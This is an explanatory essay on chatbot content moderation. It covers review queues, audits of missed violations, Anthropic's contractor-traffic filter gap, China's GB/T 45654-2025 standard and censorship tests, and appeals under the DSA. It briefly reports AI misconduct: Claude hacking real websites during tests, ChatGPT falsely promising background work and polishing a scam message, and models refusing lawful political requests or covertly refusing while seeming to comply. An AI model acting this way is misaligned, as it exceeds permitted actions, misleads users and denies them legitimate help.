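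Neither analysis directly tests the arrangement in this section's example, where software settles nearly all the cases alone and people settle the rest. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the machine's input and then made the final decision on the same case. Only three of the 2024 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, but with so much uncertainty that the true effect could be a loss. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work correlated with better results on both measures, but the researchers warn that experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

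In content moderation, *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) is a case study in handing a model only some of the decisions. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) studies volunteers who add context to misleading posts, and reports that their notes improved because the feedback made them address opposing arguments. It also describes earlier work in which notes by a language model were rated significantly more helpful than notes people had written for the same posts. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations did better on creative tasks than on choices between fixed options. Writing a note is closer to a creative task, so combining people and models looks more promising there than for a reviewer who must pick "violation" or "no violation".

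### Leaning too much on the machine's verdict

A reviewer who sees "violation, 94%" above a chat may agree without reading it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research on this habit, known as automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow a system's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem it didn't flag. If software highlights an insult, for example, a reviewer may judge the insult and miss a threat three messages later.

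False alarms have the opposite effect, leading people to ignore the machine. In the fast classifier's queue, a reviewer would see about 55 false flags for every real one, and after a few weeks might well dismiss flags out of habit. The slow classifier saves hours of review, and because one in four of its flags is real, it also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert.

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to a decision before they see the machine's recommendation, which reduced over-reliance in experiments. Explanations are less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can make people rely on the machine even more, but they help when checking the machine's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. For example, a reviewer can check a note that quotes the exact message containing a threat more quickly than a remark about the user's "hostile intent." Of the two large analyses,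 the one from 2024 found that explanations made no significant difference, but in the one from 2026 they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

A provider can measure how much its reviewers defer to the software by showing them some old cases with the software's verdict reversed. If they accept the false verdict much more often than they make the same mistake without seeing a verdict, their review adds little to the automatic decision.

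### Language models that read the case first

The slow classifier in the example could be a language model, which can also prepare cases for the reviewers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a model that decides easy cases quickly and explains its reasoning to human experts on hard ones, where culture, context or intent is unclear. The model can point out which clause of a long policy applies. It can also flag reviewers' written decisions that are vague or based on a misunderstanding of the content.

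Suppose such a briefing cuts the time per case from three minutes to two. For the 331 cases, that saves about five and a half hours a day, worth 110 in the units used above. Each missed violation is a loss of 100, so if reviewers trust the briefing and miss just two more of the day's 81 violations as a result, the provider is worse off. A provider could easily make this bad trade without noticing, because extra misses are harder to measure than time saved.

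Language models may also rely on other software. *Trusting the Tool* investigates whether models that check code for security flaws rely too much on another program's assurances. A moderation model that can see the fast classifier's score might have the same weakness. If so, its mistakes would not be independent of the classifier's, and the 331 cases in the example would be an underestimate. A simple precaution is to withhold the score until the model has given its own verdict.

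Models can also search for problems that no filter was designed to catch. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The models looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and considered whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

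This search starts from unhappy users, so it will miss violations that satisfy the user who requested them. In another conversation, ChatGPT had polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common form of romance scam. The search found it because the draft itself contained expressions of distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

### Auditing the traffic that nobody flagged

To estimate what its filters miss, a provider can have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, but this method is weak for rare violations. Suppose the reviewers read 10,000 conversations and find no violations. If the true rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The audit therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly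 3/n after n samples with no violations.

In the example, 3 in 10,000 would mean about 300 missed violations a day, three times as many as actually occur. If the fast classifier caught 90 and missed 300, its recall would be 23%, and a clean audit could not rule that out, even though the true recall is 90%. The audit would also take 500 hours, about twice as long as reading everything the fast classifier flags. Because the classifier really misses ten violations a day, about nine in ten such audits would find no violations.

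A better audit samples more heavily where violations are likely. Suppose 20,000 conversations score just below the fast classifier's threshold and contain eight of the ten violations it missed. Reading a random quarter of them would find two violations on average, and the provider can multiply the number found by four to estimate the total in that group. Reading 5,000 conversations chosen at random from all unflagged traffic would find 0.05 on average. The provider still needs a random sample of the low-scoring conversations, because those contain the violations that the classifier fails to recognise at all.

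Comparing two detection methods can also help estimate the total number of violations. If the classifier finds 90 violations, an unrelated method finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists, the classifier caught 90% of what the other method found. That suggests a total of about 100. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many reappear in the next catch. But if both methods are good at catching the same obvious cases, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

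These methods don't work for conversations missing from the records that auditors search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had hacked real websites during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that it found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. An AI agent that helped select those transcripts had missed some. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for the outside evaluator METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

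### Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic

By then, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, had disclosed a much larger gap in the company's filters against biological weapons. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the report's main passages.

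The cause was a single setting, a marker meant for internal use, that switched off both blocking and logging. As a result, the system kept no record of what the classifiers would have caught and sent nothing to reviewers. Better thresholds or more staff would not have helped, because no case from these platforms could enter the queue.

Anthropic deliberately exempts some customers from these classifiers, and checks by hand that each organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps information secure. Anthropic did not check the contractors this way. Outside firms had vetted them, and Anthropic conceded that many of those firms could not have screened out people seeking chemical or biological weapons. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

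To find out what had happened, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that contractors and its own staff had sent through these systems. Claude marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors attacked a model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the contractor exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have been used for good or harm. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

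That conclusion is plausible but less secure than the size of the search suggests. It depends on Sonnet 5's recall, for which The Next Web gives no figure. The sample of 30 is also small. Even if all 30 were harmless, about 35 of the 378 could still have been misuse, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. An attacker would also most likely have hidden among those exercises, since Anthropic wrote that such a person could probably have got hired to attack its models.

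Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its earlier risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low" and concluded that other gaps of this kind are now more likely to exist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that this was the right thing to worry about and was struck by how long such mistakes last. He wrote that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had simply gone around them.

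A simple audit could have caught the problem within days. The contractors produced about 400,000 exchanges a day on average. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary traffic, a working classifier would have stopped about 200 a day, and probably more because some contractors were trying to provoke it. A complete lack of flags on such a busy platform is a sign that the filter is broken. The provider can compare the number of exchanges on each route with the number its classifiers checked, and send a known test case down each route every day. It should also keep the switch for logging separate from the switch for blocking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* includes plans for controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

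## China's standard and what its chatbots block

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves what their filters look for and how many harmless questions a model may refuse. In China, a national standard gives providers figures for both. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), usually known by its number, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft it, along with several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

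The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but providers have a strong reason to follow it. Under China's Interim Measures of 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering the public a chatbot that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The standard supports that procedure. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the regulator's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which run on models already on file, had registered with local offices.

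### What providers have to do

The standard defines unsafe content with a list of 31 risks. Eight fall under violations of "socialist core values", which cover incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation, and five are commercial offences, such as copyright infringement. The last two, grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones, apply to services in fields like medicine and finance.

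In tests, at least 90% of the model's output must be free of all 31 risks. Only output before any other processing counts, so the figure measures the model's training and not the service's filters. A model can pass even if it gives forbidden answers to one test question in ten, and the filters have to catch such answers. It should fail much less often in ordinary use, because the test questions are meant to provoke risky answers.

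Providers must also check what users type, using keywords, classifiers and other means. They must announce a limit on illegal or "unhealthy" messages and suspend, or take similar steps against, users who exceed it. The standard's forerunner, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), set the limit at three such messages in a row or five in a day, but the 2025 text lets each provider choose its own. A fixed limit is harsh when the filter makes mistakes, because a history student who rephrases a wrongly blocked question twice reaches three in a row.

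The standard requires providers to have enough monitoring staff for the size of their service, but it gives no ratio. The staff's duties include following national policy and analysing outside complaints. They do not have to read each flagged conversation or approve each suspension, so their job differs from that of OpenAI's reviewers. The standard is stricter about human review in training, where at least one reviewer must approve every labelled example that teaches the model to answer safely.

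A model that runs on the user's device needs a security module that checks its output with keyword libraries or similar technology and downloads new lists when the device is online. Three of the 133 services that completed the filing in September and October 2026 run on phones. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, a separate guide from September 2025 recommends an incident response team and regular drills for emergencies, alongside the keyword libraries.

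### The figures in Appendix B

Many of the standard's most specific figures come from Appendix B, which is labeled "for reference". The appendix describes how an assessor can test whether a provider meets the requirements in the main text.

| | Requirement in the main text | Test in Appendix B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | At least 90% free of the 31 risks | People judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and software judges the answers to at least 1,000 |
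| Refusals | Refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal or unhealthy content; answer all others | The model refuses at least 95% of 300 or more questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of 300 or more it should answer |
| Users' messages | Check them with keywords, classifiers and other means | Look for the checks in the technical documents |
| Repeated violations | Announce a limit and act when users exceed it | Confirm that the rule is public and contains a limit |
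| Monitoring staff | Enough for the size of the service | Read the staffing documents and interview the staff |

To prepare for these tests, the provider builds a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries and updates it at least weekly. The library needs 200 entries for each of the eight risks under socialist core values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums account for 2,500 entries, and the provider can distribute the other 7,500 as it likes. Appendix B describes the library as a tool for assessment, and the rule on checking users' messages sets no minimum size for a keyword list, but a company that has built the library would probably use it to check messages too.

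The provider also writes 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, plus 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should not refuse. It updates them monthly. The questions that the model should not refuse must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that avoids all discussion of Chinese politics would fail, which gives providers a reason to limit over-blocking.

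The refusal test distinguishes between models fairly well. With 300 questions, the 5% limit allows 15 refusals, and a model whose true refusal rate is 7% would pass only about one time in ten. A greater weakness is that providers can write easy questions. But the regulator does not rely entirely on providers' own tests. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised official teams that audited models' answers to politically sensitive questions.

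In the 2024 document, the keyword library, the question banks and the sampling tests were in the main text. But the figure of 10,000 was a recommendation, marked by the word "should", and could not affect the overall result of an assessment. The limits on refusals were firm requirements, but in 2025 they moved to the appendix, while the 90% pass rate stayed in the main text. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard into English, questions how far anyone can enforce its stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

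### Five chatbots and 80 questions

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a February 2026 computer security conference paper by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, measures what five Chinese chatbots blocked. The team worked with three experts on information controls in China to write 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed each version into each chatbot's website five times, in a new chat each time, with web search available. The team recorded what the page displayed and what data the browser received.

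The 2024 document applied at the time because the new standard came out a month later. The table shows how many versions each service blocked at least once in the five runs.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Total of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 (37%) |
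| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 (6%) |

A user who asked one of these questions once would be blocked less often than the totals suggest. Baidu-Chat blocked 504 of 1,200 attempts (42%), Kimi 384 (32%) and DeepSeek 230 (19%). The experts had also picked questions likely to cause trouble, so even these lower shares are a poor guide to ordinary use. The study included no harmless questions for comparison, so it cannot provide a false-positive rate either.

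The services blocked content at different stages. About three-quarters of Qwen's blocks were based on the question alone, while nearly four-fifths of Baidu-Chat's were based on the answer. Almost a third of Kimi's blocks came after it had finished a web search but before it had written anything.

### Why the same question got different results

Blocks on the question were consistent across runs. Qwen's input filter stopped 33 versions, each in all five runs, and blocks by DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao were just as consistent. In both Chinese scripts, all four chatbots blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and a question about "May 35th", a coded reference to 4 June, the date of the crackdown.

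Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese at this stage, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when they were asked in English, but usually answered them in Chinese. Separate word lists for each language would produce this pattern, although the team could not inspect the lists.

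Output blocking varied far more between runs than input blocking. Counting each version separately for each service, Ablove and colleagues found 349 cases of output blocking, but the service blocked the answer in all five runs in only 29 of them (8%). An input filter checks identical text every time, but the model writes a new answer in each run, which may or may not contain something the output filter blocks. Answers to "Who is the leader of China?" nearly always name Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek removed its answer in at least four of the five runs in every language.

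The 8% figure may make the output filters look more erratic than they are. If half of a model's answers to a question contain a forbidden phrase, a filter that never misses the phrase will block five answers in a row only about 3% of the time. Even if 80% of the answers contain it, the filter will block five in a row only about a third of the time. To measure the filter's consistency, someone would have to give it the same answer repeatedly, which outsiders could not do.

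### Answers that arrived before the block

These chatbots stream their answers, so a block can come after much of the text has been sent. When DeepSeek or Qwen blocked an answer, the user's machine had already received, on average, nearly as much text as in a normal answer. Kimi tended to stop earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two.

In one example, Qwen sent two complete sentences naming Xi as China's leader to the user's machine, but the page showed a warning about "inappropriate content". Sometimes a user could read the answer for a moment before it vanished. When a block followed a web search, the links had also already arrived, about 27 per question for Kimi. Microsoft's default setting, which checks text before releasing it, would keep blocked text from reaching the user's machine.

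DeepSeek was still removing text it had already shown in November 2026. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes asking it in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek found 29 search results and began to summarise them, noting that the regulator's clean-up campaigns target "extreme feminism". Then a one-line refusal replaced the whole answer. Text disappeared twice in the test, which put six questions to nine models and was too small to estimate how often this happens.

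### What the traffic could not reveal

Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by filters outside the model. They also noticed 57 refusals by the models themselves, 36 of them from DeepSeek. These refusals were less consistent than the input filters' blocks. On average, a question that drew a refusal did so in about three of five runs.

Training can also change what an answer contains. When asked in Simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang was dismissed, Qwen described a normal rotation of officials in one run and mentioned reports about his private life in the other four. If a model has been trained to decline a question or repeat the official account, the filter has little left to block, so Doubao's small number of blocks is weak evidence that it was the most open of the five.

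The traffic could not show whether anyone at these companies reads blocked chats, who adds words to the lists or how often users lose access. Doubao sent the browser an internal risk code between 0 and 13, and every blocked chat had one of four codes. Its system therefore probably grades conversations more finely than "allow" or "block", but the effects of the other codes are unknown.

### Later tests of the models' answers

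Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, in 100 conversations each, and measured refusals and errors in the answers. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

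On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller, so technical weakness cannot explain most of the gap on sensitive ones. The low figure for ChatGLM also fits a political explanation, because that version came out before the Interim Measures took effect. But ChatGLM's academic origins may account for some of the difference. Pan and Xu do not claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals.

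Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer versions of DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen with a better-controlled comparison. They asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. In English, the four models refused 86.1% of requests set in China and 24.0% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user towards official channels for Chinese cities. American models also refused 22.9% of requests set in China, but none in the foreign setting.

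The four Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but only 41.7% of requests to criticise the government without mobilising anyone. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media also removed calls to collective action more readily than criticism. Still, 41.7% is a high rate for plain criticism, and it does not come from mistaking criticism for mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues had the models classify such requests instead of answering them, three of the four recognised 95.2% of the critical ones as not mobilising anyone. Doubao, which had blocked the least in March 2025, was the only one that sometimes refused to classify them.

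The gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was about 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English. This is partly because the models deflected, for instance with a heavily qualified reply, in 23% of answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only outright refusals therefore underestimates how often Chinese-speaking users get no real help.

Liu and colleagues counted a block by the service as a refusal, so their figures combine the effects of filters and training. The distinction matters for downloadable models, which keep their trained behaviour but not the filters on the provider's servers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that some restrictions are trained. DeepSeek's R1 avoids sensitive subjects in several languages, and so do smaller models trained on its answers. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off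 limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Alibaba's downloadable Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

Chinese models differ considerably. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of sensitive questions to models from several countries and found that some Chinese ones criticised the government freely. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited United Nations documentation.

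### A safety baseline and a censorship system

The regulator said in its November notice that it aims to promote the innovative development and orderly use of generative AI. The introduction to the standard cites new cybersecurity risks and an urgent need for a safety baseline. Much of the text would be uncontroversial elsewhere. Providers must get people's consent before training on their personal information, and parents must be able to limit how long children use a service. Users must have a convenient way to stop a company from training on their messages, such as an option within four clicks of the main screen.

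The political restrictions are just as explicit. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu call the result censorship, which they define as content restrictions that a government forces companies to carry out. They quote the regulator, which praised companies in its report on a 2025 enforcement campaign for improving "the accuracy of blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content". The companies used the same classifiers and word lists to block both kinds of content.

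Enforcement extends well beyond the companies that file. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of the 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information. Only about 2,200 services and applications had completed filing or registration by October. If the regulator counts products in a similar way, most of the offenders had never gone through the procedure that the standard supports.

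"Harming the national image" has no clear boundary, and a provider that could face a fine or closure will worry far more about missing a violation than about frustrating a user. It will therefore set a lower threshold for blocking, as in the earlier calculation with unequal losses. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason the models refuse so much ordinary criticism. They add that the government also loses information, because complaints can alert it to corruption and failed policies.

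The limit on refusals could counteract this pressure, but the test as written measures how often the model refuses, so a block by a separate filter may not count as a refusal. In that case, DeepSeek's model could pass by answering "Who is the leader of China?" even if its output filter removed the answer every time.

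## Notices, appeals and the correction of mistakes

When a filter blocks a harmless question, the user usually knows about the mistake before the provider does. The provider can find out by telling users what happened, letting them object and having someone review the case. Chatbot companies are much more likely to do this for a closed account than for a blocked answer.

### From a notice to a corrected filter

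Suppose a provider's software bans a novelist because a classifier mistook chapters of her thriller for plans for a shooting. In a useful notice, the provider would name the rule, identify the conversation, say whether software or a person made the decision, and explain how to appeal. If the provider mentions only "a violation of our policies", she has to guess which of several hundred chats to explain.

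Suppose a banned writer appeals and sends the outline of her book. At Anthropic, a banned user must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, and the company's Safeguards team can then investigate. Someone who did not make the original decision should review the appeal, preferably before seeing the classifier's score. Running the same classifier on the same chapters would repeat the mistake.

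Reversing a mistaken ban on a novelist helps that user, but the classifier may still ban other thriller writers for similar chapters. If a word-list entry caused the mistake, the provider can add an exception. If many reversed cases scored just above the threshold, the provider can test a higher threshold. It can also label the novelist's chapters as acceptable and add them to the training data. But successful appeals contain only false positives, so a classifier retrained on them alone would become too lenient. The training data also needs confirmed violations, including some that the filter missed.

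The provider should also look for other people affected by the same fault. If a bad rule wrongly closed 1,000 accounts and 35 of their owners appealed, granting every appeal would still leave 965 accounts closed.

### Why a blocked answer often leaves nothing to appeal

A social network can restore a post it wrongly removed, and a chatbot provider can reopen an account it closed by mistake. But if a chatbot's filter blocks a prompt, the model never writes an answer, so there is nothing to restore. If the filter blocks a finished answer, the provider could release it later, but by then the user has probably rephrased the question or gone elsewhere.

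A blocked user can try again in a few seconds, and the model may write something different that passes the filter. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) quotes the image generator DreamStudio's advice that users unhappy with a blurred picture try a different prompt. The user may then get a picture, but the provider doesn't learn whether the block was wrong. People who want forbidden pictures also rephrase their requests, so the provider can learn little from a successful second attempt until someone reads both prompts.

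Some refusals are hard to recognise. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes replies that seem to go along with a request but never fulfil it, which are increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. A user who asks for a scathing book review and gets a mild one may conclude that the model writes badly, and so would have no reason to appeal.

Asking the chatbot for an explanation rarely helps. Gao and colleagues quote one user who asked for four pencil sketches of foxes. One was blocked, and ChatGPT replied that it didn't know why. Other users got explanations that made no sense. Like Allan Brooks, they may have been asking a model that had no access to what the filters had done.

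### What 14 companies offered and what users complained about

Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago read the policies of 14 American text and image generators, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They collected most of the policies in September 2024 and found the relevant rules spread across 44 web pages.

Only five of the 14 companies clearly described in their policies a way to appeal without going to court, and most of these appeals covered account restrictions rather than blocked prompts or answers. Only three mentioned feedback from users who thought a block was wrong. Twelve held users responsible for both what they typed and what the model produced. Some companies may have complaint procedures that their policies don't describe, but users are unlikely to find and use them.

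Social networks' policies are also vague about AI-generated posts. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only Reddit and X described appeals when discussing how they moderate such posts, and neither explained how it handled appeals.

To learn about users' experiences, the Chicago team searched seven Reddit forums for words such as "censor", "ban" and "filter". It found 5,185 posts, of which 1,123 were relevant, and analysed a random sample of 130 relevant posts along with 3,839 comments. The posts covered six tools and dealt with creative work, such as stories and pictures. At least two researchers classified each post, but the team did not calculate how often they agreed.

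Users reported that the six tools generally blocked obvious pornography, scams and hate speech. But they complained of false positives in five of the tools, and said that in all six the filters ignored the context of fiction or art. One user found that ChatGPT's image generator blocked the word "headshot" in a request for a portrait. Copilot's image generator refused to draw Batman and Catwoman getting married, but accepted the same request for Nightwing and Starfire, two other comic-book heroes.

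The complaints about appeals covered three of the tools. A user banned by OpenAI waited five months to get the account back. A Midjourney user who appealed against a blocked prompt got an automated reply that Midjourney's "AI moderator" had classified the prompt as probably breaking the rules.

Another user received so many warnings for harmless requests that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using the image generator. A provider that counts blocked prompts would miss this harm, and might see fewer blocks after frustrated users leave.

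The study cannot show how often filters make mistakes, because a search for "censor" and "ban" mostly finds people with complaints, and the researchers usually had only the user's word that a request was harmless. The posts also date from October 2024 or earlier, so they describe older models and filters. Gao and colleagues attribute one common complaint, that chatbots made stories bland or cheerful, mainly to the models' training, which changing a filter would not fix.

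App reviews show a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), 55% of reviews expressed dissatisfaction with content policies and 28% were positive. About 23% of users objected to limits on mature or violent stories, while 6% thought moderation let too much through. Users notice at once when a request fails, but those who get forbidden material they wanted have no reason to complain, so the roughly fourfold difference in complaints doesn't measure how much more common over-blocking is than under-blocking.

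Gao and colleagues recommend telling users which rule a request may have broken and whether the filter blocked the prompt or the answer. When a mistake is likely, they prefer a warning or a modified answer to a complete block. They also want companies to publish their lists of banned words. A published list would have helped the person whose portrait request was blocked, but it would also help people avoid the listed words when asking for forbidden pictures. A company could instead name only the word that triggered the block, which would reveal less of the list.

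### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the European Union, some of these steps are legal duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, regulates "intermediary services", such as internet providers, web hosts and social networks. Its duties depend on the type of service, and small companies are exempt from those in Articles 15 and 20.

| Article | Who has to comply | What they have to do |
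|---|---|---|
| 15 | All intermediary services | Publish regular reports on moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools |
| 17 | Hosting services, which store information for users | Give users specific reasons for a removal, suspension or ban, and disclose any use of automated tools |
| 20 | Online platforms, which also spread that information to the public | Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and reverse wrong decisions without undue delay |

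Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. A platform may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this may allow staff to supervise the process without examining every complaint. On that reading, a platform could use a model to decide routine appeals while employees check samples and handle difficult cases.

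The DSA fits chatbots awkwardly. Article 17 applies when a company restricts someone because of information that person provided. A ban over a user's prompts or uploads fits this fairly well, but a blocked answer does not, because the model wrote it. Joan Barata, a legal scholar quoted by Tech Policy Press, doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the law's main categories. Barata also noted that some of a chatbot's content policies exist only in its technical design, not as written rules. A provider would struggle to give a specific reason for a refusal that comes from training.

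Anthropic reports under the DSA only on "certain features" of Claude.ai. Its February 2026 overview covers moderation of those features from May to December 2025. It does not name the features, but web search is probably one, since the overview describes how Anthropic and its search provider block web addresses. An error rate for those features would not necessarily apply to ordinary conversations with Claude.

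OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers services including ChatGPT, its search function and GPTs, the custom versions that users build. Users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but the letter does not specify which. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so its suspension figures include people who never lost access.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

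The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This category is for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

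By January 2027, OpenAI must start to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web.

The designation does not by itself give users a right to appeal under Article 20, because that article applies to online platforms. Article 17 applies to search engines only if they count as hosting services, which legal scholars dispute. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that they do count, because they store users' queries. They consider ChatGPT a mixture of search engine and platform, partly because it also offers custom GPTs, and think OpenAI should have to address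 the risks of both.

But calling ChatGPT a platform might also have helped OpenAI avoid liability. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, explains that platforms generally get legal protection because other people upload the content. Applying that protection to a chatbot would imply that the model's answers come from someone other than the company. The US dispute over whether Section 230 protects a company's own model raises much the same question.

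It is unclear how far the new duties cover conversations that don't involve a web search. In Stan's example of a local election, the DSA should cover a request for the candidates' names but may not cover a chat about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI must also assess "related systems" and argue that the chat function may be one.

If they are right, OpenAI may have to consider whether its filters restrict freedom of expression too much. That could lead to better filters for everyone, but it would not entitle a user to have a particular blocked answer reviewed. Article 12, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, requires all intermediary services to offer users a means of contact that does not rely only on automated tools, but a right to contact the company is weaker than a right to have it reconsider a decision.

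### Anthropic's bans and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares these figures with those for the three previous half-years, the first of which had 1.1 million bans (Anthropic, 2025). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 1,000 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
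|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 33 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 51 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 36 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 35 | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold from late 2025 to early 2026, but reversals rose about 25-fold, so appeals became about three times as likely to succeed.

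Even with this increase, a large company could afford to have people read every appeal. At five minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 33,000 hours, or half a year's work for about 44 reviewers reading six hours a day. Difficult cases would take longer, but this is still far less work than reading all of a chatbot's traffic.

The 10.6% success rate covers only the bans that users appealed, about 3.5% of the total, so it is not a measure of how many bans were wrong overall. If all bans were as likely to be wrong as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million accounts would have been banned by mistake. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, the number would be 42,000, or about 0.4% of bans.

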